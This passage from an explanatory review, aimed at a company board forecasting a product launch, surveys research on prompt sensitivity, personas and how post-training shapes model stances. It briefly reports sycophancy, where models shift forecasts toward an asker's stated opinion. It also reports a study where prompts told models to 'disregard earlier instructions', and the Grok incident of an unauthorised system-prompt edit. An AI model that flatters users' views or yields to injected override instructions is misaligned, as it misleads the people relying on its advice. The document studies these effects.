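Here **g**, the gradient, records how quickly the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about such products, then sets a ceiling on the size of the change:

|log *π*(**h**₁) − log *π*(**h**₀)| ≤ ‖**g**‖ × ‖**h**₁ − **h**₀‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, measured like a distance. Rewording can change the prediction only slightly if the two states are close together or if the prediction barely responds to differences between them. Suppose the gradient has length 0.1 and the states are 5 apart. The ceiling is then 0.5, so a token with probability 0.40 under the first wording must have a probability between about 0.24 and 0.66 under the second. If the states are 20 apart, the ceiling is 2 and the range is about 0.05 to 1, which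 rules out very little.

Liu and Chu compared this with an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories. Through most of its layers, pictures of the same kind of object move closer together, which helps the network treat them alike. In language models, they found that different wordings of the same question move further apart. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between two wordings grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to keep the ceiling low. Typing errors pushed the states further apart than stray spaces and capitals, which had a larger effect than synonyms, probably because typing errors break words into unfamiliar tokens. In most of the models, the template around a question explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question itself did.

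A high ceiling shows only that the answer could change a lot. To test whether the distance matters in practice, Liu and Chu forced the two hidden states to be equal at one layer, and the models became less sensitive to the prompt. Within each model family, models with higher ceilings also tended to be more sensitive by an existing measure. The mathematics is less reliable than these tests, because the approximation is dependable only when the states are close together, and a distance of 70 may not be close. Liu and Chu acknowledge that their formula can introduce errors. They studied one token at a time in models with at most 4 billion parameters, so their account may be incomplete for a large model that writes a page of reasoning before it recommends a launch.

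### Asking the same question again

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, measured how often recent models change their answers when the prompt stays the same. They gave nine models 285 prompts, four times each, using a new conversation every time. In one prompt, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in beside it, and the model has to choose which to deal with first. On 92% of the prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol never switched between the two options, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 62% for GLM 5.3 Flash.

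Even a model with a strong preference will often fail to give four identical answers. If it picks one of two options with probability *p* each time, four independent answers agree with probability *p*⁴ + (1 − *p*)⁴, which is only 66% at *p* = 0.9. DeepSeek's result could therefore come from a model that gives its preferred answer nine times in ten on every prompt, or from one that answers consistently on most prompts and almost at random on the rest. The controls favour the second explanation. Li and colleagues wrote ten prompts in which a sturdy object replaced the person or animal, and ten in which the person or animal was in real danger. GPT-5.6 Sol never switched its answer on these twenty prompts, and DeepSeek switched on one. As in the car dilemmas, the models were least consistent when two considerations conflicted.

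Li and colleagues show that a model can answer consistently and still disagree with every person consulted. GPT-5.6 Sol attended to the person or animal first in 31% of its answers to the main prompts, although the object faced the greater damage. None of the four human raters ever did so. Li and colleagues do not, however, treat rescuing the object as the morally correct choice.

A lower temperature would make the model's answers more uniform without improving its judgment. A board that asks the same question twenty times at a temperature of 1 can count the yeses to see how divided the answers are, which it couldn't learn from twenty identical replies at a temperature of 0.

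Even at temperature zero, server load can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. The model builds every later token on the ones before it, so two replies that first differ at the tenth word can reach different conclusions. Longer replies have more chances to diverge. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a change, a 20-token reply would differ about 0.2% of the time, and a 5,000-token chain of reasoning about 39%. Riasat's near-identical lists show that variation at temperature zero can be very small when the task is a short, structured choice.

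### When the asker states an opinion

The forecast may also depend on whether a director states an opinion in the prompt. To measure this effect, the board could ask the launch question in three ways: with no opinion, with "I think we'll reach the target", and with "I think we'll miss it". Suppose the forecasts are 55%, 65% and 45%. Some movement is reasonable if the director knows the market, because the opinion is then evidence. If the director has no special knowledge, the 20-point swing is sycophancy, the tendency to give people the answer they seem to want. Oh and Demberg connect this tendency with training that encourages replies to match users' beliefs. Pradhan and colleagues found differences between models, so the board cannot assume that its own model behaves like another.

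General statements may influence a model more than facts do. Li and colleagues inserted sentences into the reasoning of four models just before they chose. The rule that people or animals come before property increased how often the models favoured the person or animal by 19 to 38 percentage points. Reminders of the physical facts moved choices towards the object by only 0.7 to 5.2 points. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of opinions, because the sentences were in the model's reasoning rather than in a user's message. It suggests that a director who opens with "we have always been a company that takes risks" may shift the advice more than one who pastes in last year's sales.

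The asker's opinions are also harder to average away than other features of the wording. If one optimistic director writes all twenty versions of the question, every version may push the model towards optimistic answers, and the average will then be optimistic too. Having a sceptical colleague write half of them would help more.

### Why accuracy can stay the same when answers change

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity found in these experiments comes from the scoring. Many tests compare the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options, or search the reply for an answer in a fixed format, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counts as wrong. Hua and colleagues gave seven models six tests with 12 prompt templates. They scored most of the tests in the usual way, and all of them with another language model that judged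 whether each reply matched the correct answer. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy under the usual scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Human markers mostly agreed with the judge.

This is a serious objection to experiments that report accuracy under rigid scoring. It might explain extreme results such as GPT-4o's 33% with the question mark, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. It doesn't explain the results for the car dilemmas or the insider trading, where researchers counted which choices the models made. Oh and Demberg also set aside invalid replies, so an oddly formatted reply could not be counted as a changed answer.

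The human markers also found considerable instability when they checked the answers to 300 questions, 50 from each test, under all 12 templates. The model was right under some templates and wrong under others on 27% of the questions, and on 48% of those from GPQA-Diamond, a test of very difficult science questions. Sampling cannot be the main reason, because the software always chose the most likely token. These figures may understate how many answers changed, because a model that gave different wrong answers still counted as consistently wrong.

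Stable accuracy and unstable answers are compatible because gains and losses cancel. Suppose the board tests a model on 100 past launches with two wordings, A and B, and gets these results:

| | Right under B | Wrong under B |
|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong under A | 10 | 20 |

The model is right about 70 launches under each wording, so its accuracy is the same. But for 20 launches, whether the board gets the right answer depends on which wording it uses. Switching from one wording to the other corrects 10 answers and makes 10 others wrong. The change in accuracy is the difference between those two numbers, which is zero, while the number of flips is their sum.

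Flips affect the average score even less on longer tests. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 860 are steady and 140 are answered correctly under a random half of the wordings. If the 140 vary independently, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.25), or about 5.9, which is 0.6 percentage points. This is close to what Hua and colleagues measured for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where 86% of the checked questions were steady and accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Somebody choosing between two models can reasonably rely on the averages, but the board is deciding on a single launch, and the model's answer may depend on the wording, as it does for the 140 questions.

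Forecasts behave in much the same way. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, asked four models 100 questions about events in late 2024, using 38 prompts and a temperature of zero. One prompt only requested a probability, and the others added something, such as an instruction to think step by step or to start from how often similar events had happened. Compared with the plain request, 35 of the 37 additions changed the average Brier score (where lower is better) by no more than 0.014, and none of these changes was statistically significant in the main analysis. The other two made the forecasts worse. An instruction to use Bayesian reasoning, a formal method of updating probabilities on new evidence, raised the score by 0.030. It also made the forecasts more confident, increasing their average distance from 50% from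 13 to 20 percentage points.

Individual forecasts changed much more than the averages did. The standard deviation of the change in a question's Brier score was between 0.07 and 0.17, depending on the prompt. For an event that happens, raising the forecast from 50% to 60% improves the score by 0.09, so changes of roughly ten percentage points must have been common. Telling the models that the stakes were high gave them no evidence about the event. Its average effect on the score was close to zero, but the standard deviation of the change was 0.09.

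In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues combined instructions into longer prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Again only one prompt had a significant effect on accuracy, and it made forecasts worse. But the average forecast for the same 100 questions was 38% under one prompt and 50% under another. Moving a perfect forecast by 12 points worsens its Brier score by only 0.12², or about 0.014. Yet a shift that large might determine whether a company that breaks even at 60% goes ahead with a launch.

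The study is good evidence that clever prompts do little to improve accuracy, at least in models of that generation, but weaker evidence that wording doesn't harm it. The models' Brier scores in the first experiment were between 0.208 and 0.227, not much better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, so they had little accuracy to lose. Most of the prompts also told the model how to think rather than just rephrasing the question.

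### Whether newer models are steadier

Some families of models show signs of improvement. Llama-3.1-70B gave the same answer to all 16 of Oh and Demberg's versions about ten times as often as Llama-3-8B, but still in only a small minority of cases. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, argues that later systems depend less on carefully constructed examples but still respond to changes in phrasing, output format, available tools and how a task is divided over a conversation. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions still do worse when the instructions use valid phrasings absent from their training.

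More capable models are not always steadier. Su and colleagues found no benefit from size, and typing errors reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy more when it reasoned for longer. Models current in October 2026 differed by 30 points in how often they repeated their answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's 92% is encouraging, but it only measures how often the model repeated its answers. The trading agents also had a stable rate under each version of their scenario, yet changing the company name changed that rate.

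A board can measure this for its own model in an afternoon. It could have several people, some hopeful and some doubtful, write ten versions of the launch question, then ask the model each version five times in new conversations and average the five answers. For the company that breaks even at 60%, the most useful result is how many of the ten averages are above 60% and how many are below.

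## Experiments that change the system prompt or the persona

Rewording a question should not change the answer. A persona, whether set in the system prompt or in the question itself, should change some things about the answer, but it causes problems when it changes the wrong ones. For example, a board that asks the model to answer as a cautious economist may want more attention to risks, but presumably not different facts about last year's sales.

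Experiments on personas need two comparisons, one with the same model and no persona, and one with an unrelated persona. Any extra text can change an answer, so without the second comparison researchers can't tell whether the model responded to the role or only to the added text.

### Factual questions

Prompting guides often recommend opening with a line such as "You are an expert in economics". In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) set three criteria for such lines: an expert persona should never make a model less accurate, irrelevant details should make no difference, and expertise closer to the task should help. They then tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, at a temperature of zero.

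The expert personas mostly met the first requirement. Accuracy improved or did not change significantly on 78 to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Personas tailored to the individual question, such as an expert in Minoan civilization, raised accuracy slightly on average, while a fixed expert persona for a whole subject did not raise it significantly.

Irrelevant details reduced accuracy more. The models received one of twelve names ("Your name is Gustavo") or one of six favourite colours, and on some tasks accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. This is a worst case, because each task's figure is for the name or colour in its group that lowered accuracy most. But even the smallest task had 200 questions, so chance cannot explain a fall that large. Larger models were no more robust. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes helped the two with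 at least 70 billion parameters but tended to make the smaller ones worse.

Experts did worse in Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. Hu and colleagues wrote expert personas in three lengths and tested them on the MMLU knowledge test. In their main experiment the model scored 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. They suggest that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. Their results for five models also include the average over all twelve of their personas, most of which had nothing to do with the question:

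| Model | No persona | Average of 12 personas | Matching expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

The matching expert persona did little better than an arbitrary one, and slightly worse in two models, so most of the loss seems to come from having any persona at all. Some of the loss may come from scoring that missed answers because of their form. With the matching expert, Llama-3.1-8B's score on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Lost knowledge alone would not normally push a score below the guessing rate. Hua and colleagues found this scoring problem in many tests of prompt sensitivity.

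On open-ended tasks, which another model marked from 1 to 10, long expert personas raised the average mark by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science questions, but lowered it by 0.65 for coding. Without a persona, Mistral-7B correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. As a mathematics expert, it counted nine outcomes below 3 instead of one. Hu and colleagues list writing among the tasks that benefit, but the evidence is weak, since the writing expert persona raised only Qwen2.5-7B's mark, from 7.20 to 7.30, and lowered the marks of the other four models. The benefit was clearer for refusals, where a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of manipulative requests that the model refused on one test from 53% to 71%. Hu and colleagues conclude that personas help with what post-training teaches, such as format, tone and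 refusal, and interfere with knowledge from pretraining.

The two studies disagree about whether expert personas reduce accuracy, and differences in method explain only part of the disagreement. Luz de Araujo and colleagues counted a loss only if it was statistically significant, and a three-point drop on an 800-question task might not be. But they still found no overall loss from expert personas when they pooled all the tasks and models. Hu and colleagues tested only small models, and the losses they found varied enormously in size. Either way, telling a model it is an expert does not reliably make it more accurate.

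The direction of the effect can depend on the model. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 multiple-choice questions about the customs of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria, and had native speakers check them. The models answered in English and Igbo, both without a persona and with ten different ones, which combined five roles, such as a professor or a widowed woman, with two Nigerian states.

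| Model | No persona | Average with a persona | Gap between best and worst role (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.2% | 98.3% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 93.3% | 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 89.6% | 89.9% | 0.9 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 93.2% | 87.7% | 1.4 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 81.5% | 78.6% | 2.6 |
| LLaMA 3 8B Lite | 71.6% | 71.8% | 1.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 59.8% | 70.2% | 4.7 |

An eighth model mostly returned empty replies. Every persona raised the accuracy of LLaMA 3.1 8B and lowered that of AfriqueQwen, which has extra training on African languages. The choice of persona mattered much less. Uzor and colleagues think the personas only prompted LLaMA 3.1 8B to answer more carefully, since a line of text cannot supply cultural knowledge that the model lacks.

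The two closed commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had gaps between roles of at most 0.8 points, but the test gave little opportunity for larger gaps because Gemini had almost no room to improve and the correct option was the same for both states. Multiple-choice scores also don't measure how well a model explains its answers. On a sample of the questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87% of the time, but a native speaker judged only 2.3% of its written explanations fully correct. Uzor and colleagues did not test how personas affect explanations, which are closer to what a board would read.

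### Forecasts

The largest test of personas in forecasting found almost no effect. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o answer the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters, which covers euro-area inflation, growth and unemployment. They gave it 2,368 personas, each a short biography of somebody with an interest in the European economy, and ran every persona through 50 survey rounds from 2013 to 2025. For comparison, they ran each round 100 times with the same prompt but no biography.

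Removing the biographies changed the average error by 0.01 percentage points (*p* = 0.31). If biographies had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in ten. The estimate is also fairly precise. The test statistic was about 1, so the standard error is about 0.01 points, which makes an effect much larger than 0.03 points unlikely. By comparison, average forecast errors up to 2023 ranged from 0.1 to 1.3 points.

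The choice of biographies limits how far this result applies. Iadisernia and Camassa discarded every biography that expressed an opinion, such as that of an economist who was optimistic about growth. The rest differed mainly in their interests, and an interest in trade is no reason to expect higher inflation. They would also have excluded an eager sales director, so the board can't learn from the study how much such a persona would raise a sales forecast. They also cite an earlier study of the equivalent American survey, in which forecasts became less accurate without personas modelled on the survey's participants.

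GPT-4o's median forecast was about as accurate as the median of the professional panel, which had nearly 60 members per round. In about half of the sixteen comparisons for rounds up to 2023, the two had the same average error. GPT-4o did better on growth two years ahead (an error of 0.60 points against the panel's 0.90) and worse on current-year unemployment (0.20 against 0.10). Results were mixed in the six rounds after its training data ended. It did worse on current-year inflation (0.10 against 0.01) but better on current-year unemployment (0.05 against 0.15).

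This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it looks, because every prompt included the panel's median forecasts from the previous round, the latest official figures and the central bank's most recent statement. A model that repeated the old medians with small adjustments would have come close to the panel's new ones. For rounds before the end of 2023, GPT-4o might also have learned the outcomes in training. The study therefore can't show what GPT-4o would add to the panel.

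Although the personas had thousands of different biographies, their forecasts varied far less than the professionals' did. The standard deviation of current-year inflation forecasts was typically 0.03 points among the personas and 0.16 among the professionals. For long-term unemployment, the figures were 0.02 and 0.58, respectively. A panel of personas may therefore fail to reproduce the range of opinion in a panel of experts.

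### Advice and strategic choices

Advice depends on values as well as facts, so there is more reason for it to change with the persona. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether it does with 600 questions from an online forum about conflicts at work, among friends, in families and in couples. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered them in English without a persona, in English as "a native speaker" of one of twelve other languages, and in that language.

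The models had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation or compromise. They chose confrontation in 34.1% of cases when answering in English without a persona, 32.3% when answering in English as a native speaker of another language, and 28.8% when answering in that language. The persona therefore had a much smaller effect than the change of language. Asked about a boyfriend who answers all criticism with "I didn't mean to", GPT-5.5 recommended confrontation when it answered in English as a Korean speaker, and a less direct approach when it answered in Korean.

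The 1.8-point difference between plain English and the persona means that at least 1.8% of answers changed. More may have changed in directions that cancelled out, as in the board's test on 100 past launches. Won and Hu did not ask any speakers of the twelve languages, so nobody knows which version is closer to the advice those speakers would give. A company planning a launch in Korea may get different recommendations from a Korean persona and from a question in Korean, and will need Korean colleagues to judge between them.

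Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, studied strategic choices in a game where two players each decide, every round, whether to split or steal. If both split, each gets 3 points, and if both steal, each gets 1. If only one steals, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Stealing earns more points in any single round, whatever the other player does, but over fifteen rounds two players who always split get 45 points each and two who always steal get 15 each.

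Four small open-weight models played a split-or-steal game against GPT-4.1 mini, which had a fixed prompt. The small models played as twenty characters, including a trusting psychology student and a car salesman who cares mainly about his own profit. Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds. Trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most reliably, while self-interested and coolly analytical ones stole more often when the opponent split.

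Two of the four models, phi4 and Ministral, barely responded to the personas. In most sessions they split in every round, whichever character they were playing. This is more informative than a strong response would have been, because many of the descriptions practically told the models how to behave. The two Gemma models varied more. Leon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily separate the effect of a persona from a model's default behaviour. They ran 160 sessions, only one for each combination of persona, model and temperature, and the analytical group had only two characters. Among these four models, the choice of model seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of character.

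### Why a persona's effect does not transfer

If a cautious persona lowers one model's forecasts, will it lower another's by as much? Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tried to answer questions of this kind with a precise measure. They gave a model two options, A and B, and two personas that differed in one attribute, and computed

effect = log[*p*(A)/*p*(B)] with the first persona − log[*p*(A)/*p*(B)] with the second

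The natural logarithm of *p*(A)/*p*(B) is called the log odds of A. Suppose A is to launch and B is to wait. If a risk-tolerant persona chooses A with probability 73% and a risk-averse persona chooses it with probability 50%, the log odds are about 1 and 0, so the effect of risk tolerance is about 1. Log odds make it easier to compare effects on close and lopsided questions. An increase of 1 in the log odds raises a 50% probability to 73%, but a 90% probability only to 96%.

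Zhou and colleagues measured the effects of 57 persona attributes in seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a pretrained model and a version of it with further training. From 181 questions they estimated a gain, the number by which an attribute's effect in the first model is multiplied to predict its effect in the second, and then predicted the effects on 45 new questions. Using one gain for all attributes worked fairly well, accounting for roughly 60 to 80% of the squared size of the effects. Using separate gains for each attribute and type of question improved on this by up to 3.1 percentage points, but the improvement was clearly significant in only two pairs. These results suggest that a model's reactions to personas on some questions help to predict its reactions on others.

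The separate gains did not transfer well from one pair to another. For example, training might double the effect of risk tolerance and leave the effect of age unchanged in one pair, but double the effect of age and leave the effect of risk tolerance unchanged in another. The average gain is 1.5 in both pairs. If every effect was 1 before training, the true effects in the second pair after training are 1 for risk tolerance and 2 for age. Predicting 1.5 for both gives a total squared error of 0.5. Using the first pair's gains instead gives predictions of 2 and 1, and a total squared error of 2. Rescaling those gains to fit as well as possible reduces the error only to 1.8, which is still worse than using the average gain.

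Zhou and colleagues tried 42 transfers between pairs, allowing each set of borrowed gains one rescaling. The borrowed gains predicted worse than a single gain fitted to the new pair in 40 of them, significantly so in 29. A more flexible method of borrowing removed the significant losses but brought no significant benefit. Rewording the prompt caused a similar problem within a pair. In all six pairs tested, re-estimating the gains worked better than rescaling the old ones. Replacing only the solved examples in the prompt often did little harm.

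Rewording changed the overall strength of a model's reaction to personas much less than it changed which attributes mattered most. The gains from before and after a rewording could correlate at 0.97 to 0.99, but most of that similarity came from their shared average. When Zhou and colleagues removed that average, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63.

A trait's effect also depends on the rest of the persona. In the pretrained models, a trait added to a full character profile had only 2 to 10% of the effect it had on its own. Adding "cautious" to the end of a page-long biography may therefore have almost no effect, even if the word has a large effect when it is the whole persona.

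These results come from small models choosing between two options, and a large model that reasons before it answers may behave differently. A published finding that a cautious persona lowers forecasts by ten points may not apply to another model, or even to another phrasing of "cautious", so the board should test the persona on its own model with its own questions, which is easy to do.

A persona also doesn't reliably represent the people it describes. On survey questions, the models correctly predicted which of two groups of Americans would agree more only 57 to 70% of the time. Two random halves of the human respondents gave the same result 95% of the time. A persona of a retired customer is therefore a poor substitute for asking retired customers.

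### Characters and the default persona

These experiments bear on whether a model has a view of its own. According to the simulator account, it does not, and the helpful assistant is just another character the model can write. None of these characters necessarily speaks for the model, just as a character in a novel doesn't necessarily speak for the novelist.

The reply is that post-training makes one character the default persona, which persists to some degree even when the prompt sets another role. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) treats this default as something researchers can locate and stabilise. The persona account of Marks and colleagues combines elements of both views.

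The two accounts differ most clearly about what should happen when the persona changes. If the model is simulating a character, the character's ignorance should show in the answers. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested this with personas at several levels of education. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy often rose with the persona's education, so a less educated persona could make a model miss questions it would otherwise have got right. But across all models, each extra level of education added only 0.7 percentage points to accuracy. With the "uneducated" persona, the models still correctly answered most of the questions they got right with the default persona, which is hard to explain if they were faithfully playing the part.

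Other results are ambiguous. The near-identical forecasts from thousands of biographies seem to reflect a single underlying estimate, but every biography came with the same figures and earlier forecasts, and a good simulation of an economist might rely on those too. Phi4's constant splitting is consistent with a strong default, but it may also mean that a small model was bad at playing personas.

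However this dispute is resolved, the default persona is the best starting point for the board, because evidence of accuracy applies to the set-up that produced it. If a model earned a good Brier score with its default persona, that score is weak evidence of how well it would forecast as an eager sales director.

### When somebody else changes the prompt

The board's own experiments cannot protect it from changes made by whoever runs the service. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's explanation that somebody made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to users on the social network X, at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May. According to xAI, the change "directed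 Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change. By xAI's own account, reported in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever edited the prompt had bypassed the existing review. The company said it would add more checks to prevent this, and a team to watch around the clock for problems that its automated systems miss. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

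An edit to a shared system prompt reaches every user of the service. If twenty directors each worded the same question differently, they would all get answers under the edited prompt, and averaging those answers would not remove its effect. Users noticed the change to Grok because it was conspicuous. A line telling a consultancy's chatbot to be encouraging about new products would be much harder to detect. The board could look for such influence by asking the underlying model the same question through its developer, without the consultancy's instructions, and comparing the forecasts. Published prompts also help, if the published version is the one in use.

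### Personas as a way to gather arguments

Differences between personas are unhelpful in a forecast but can be useful earlier, while the board is still collecting considerations. By default, a model may give a balanced summary that understates the best case on either side. The board could instead ask the model for the strongest arguments in favour as a sales director who wants to launch, and the strongest arguments against as a finance director who wants to wait. Whether a point is true doesn't depend on which persona raised it. If the finance director persona says that the main retailer's contract expires in March, somebody can look up the contract.

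The probabilities that such characters state are much less useful. Suppose the sales director gives the launch a 75% chance of meeting its target and the finance director gives it 35%. Their average is 55%, so the company should wait if it needs a 60% chance to break even. If the board adds another optimistic character who also says 75%, the average rises to about 62% and the company should launch. The recommendation changes only because the board added a character, not because it learned anything new about the product.

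It is therefore better to ask the personas only for arguments, each in its own conversation, and to have staff check the factual claims. The board can then give the points that pass this check to the model's default persona in a new conversation, without saying which side they came from, and ask for a probability. Repeating this with the points in a different order would show whether the order affects the forecast.

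The roles need opposing aims, because GPT-4o gave almost identical forecasts when the biographies differed only in their interests. An impressive job title adds nothing, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that expert personas may lead people to trust a model too much. None of the studies above tested whether arguments collected from personas lead to better decisions. The board can at least count how many points were new to it and held up when checked.

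## Comparisons of a model before and after further training

A persona affects a model's answers only while it is in the prompt, but further training changes the model's parameters and so can affect every later answer, even when the user sets no persona. To measure this effect, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, before, during and after a stage of training, and ask each copy the same questions under the same settings. They can then attribute any difference larger than the usual variation between samples to the training.

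A before-and-after comparison does not show what in the training caused the difference, because training on almost any task can change how a model answers. Careful researchers therefore train a second copy on similar but harmless material. If a consultancy fine-tuned a model on its old launch reports and the model became more optimistic, training a copy on equally long reports about another subject would help show whether the content of the launch reports caused the optimism.

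### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good replies to a set of prompts. Preference training then uses comparisons between replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns from people's comparisons to give each reply a score, called the reward, and the language model then learns to write replies that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, without the second model. Both methods normally penalise the model for moving far from its starting point.

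### Which stage sets a model's stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four pretrained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through both stages. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and had GPT-4o classify the replies as supporting, neutral or opposing. Supervised fine-tuning changed the replies substantially and early in training. When Llama-3-3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral reply on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and replies, the probability of a supporting reply rose by 15 points and that of a neutral reply barely rose.

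The datasets themselves lean in these directions. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Yet developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

Preference training on two popular datasets had much less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, although their figures include a 27-point rise in support on climate change under one method. They suggest that the preferred and rejected replies in these datasets differ mainly in style and seldom in stance. To test this, they generated pairs of opposing replies to 9,453 prompts. Training Llama-3-3B with DPO to prefer the supporting replies raised its support on immigration by 53 points. Training it to prefer the opposing replies moved it only part of the way to opposition. Even with these pairs, a common form of RLHF changed its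 support by no more than 2 points, probably because that method penalizes moving away from the starting model.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly controlled the mixture of opinions in the training data. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers, and built eleven training sets in which one group's share of the answers ran from 0 to 100%. They then trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters using supervised fine-tuning, either alone or followed by one or both of DPO and another form of reinforcement learning. On questions that the training covered, the models exaggerated the imbalance between the groups. With 70% Democratic answers in the training set, a model would typically give the Democratic answer on more than 70% of the questions where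 its answer matched either party's. Models that reasoned before answering stayed closer to the training mixture.

The two studies agree that supervised fine-tuning strongly influences stances and that DPO tends to preserve the stances a model already has. Liu and colleagues gave eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B opinions that ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then trained each copy again. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture moved every copy to the middle. DPO on an even mixture left them close to where they started, and moving the extreme copies to the middle required a clear majority of opposing answers. Both studies also found that preference training can shift stances if the preferred replies consistently take one side.

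### How far a trained model can still take the other side

A strong default matters less if the user can override it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether users can still do so after further training. They used 2,953 everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers each, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, and whether to defend your view or defer when you disagree with a team leader. The dilemmas cover six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. Dierking and colleagues trained twelve copies of a model, one towards each end of each dimension, and tested them on dilemmas held back from training.

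Llama-3.1 could answer from either side on request in 88% of the dilemmas before supervised fine-tuning and in 0.9% after. A dilemma counts only if the model follows both instructions, so a copy that always picks its trained side scores zero, and the final copies almost always picked theirs. Success at identifying which answer belonged to which side also fell, from 76% to 11%.

The models lost less of their ability to take either side when they answered in their own words. On a scale where 7 is full agreement with the requested side and 4 is balanced, scores for replies to instructions that went against the training fell from 6.28 to 5.12. A board that asks a finance director persona for objections might still get some from a model that would never choose "wait" from a list, but they may be weak. The loss was reversible. Dierking and colleagues trained the final copies to recognise which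 answer fitted which side, and the share of dilemmas where they could take either side on request rose to 95%. Without such a request, they still chose their trained side 90% of the time.

The mathematics of RLHF helps to explain how a modest preference in the training data becomes a nearly fixed answer. For two possible answers, the ideal result of training is

odds after training = odds before training × exp(*β*Δ)

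where Δ is the difference in reward and *β* is larger when the penalty for leaving the starting point is weaker. Suppose "launch" and "wait" start at even odds and "launch" earns 0.1 more reward. At *β* = 10 the model says "launch" 73% of the time, and at *β* = 50 it says so 99% of the time.

Dierking and colleagues saw something similar when they trained on conflicting preferences. With the weakest penalty, Llama-3.1 chose the target side on 92% of the dilemmas after training on unanimous preferences, 93% when a quarter of the preferences favoured the other side, and 70% when the split was 55 to 45. So if a quarter of the people whose judgments went into such a model disagreed with its answers, repeated questioning would barely reveal the disagreement.

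### Steadier answers without better ones

Training on one side's opinions can also make a model harder to sway. Liu and colleagues told copies of Llama-3.1-8B that a source endorsed the other party's answer, and counted how often they switched to it. Copies that went through two stages of training and had balanced opinions after both stages switched 21% of the time. Consistently Republican copies practically never switched, and consistently Democratic ones switched 2% of the time. When the prompt told the copies to disregard earlier instructions and give the other party's answer, the balanced copies switched 58% of the time, the Republican ones 2% and the Democratic ones 14%.

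Both partisan copies resist such prompts better than the balanced one, but this is no evidence that either is right, because their answers to these questions mostly contradict each other. A board that judged the copies by this resistance would prefer either partisan copy to the balanced one.

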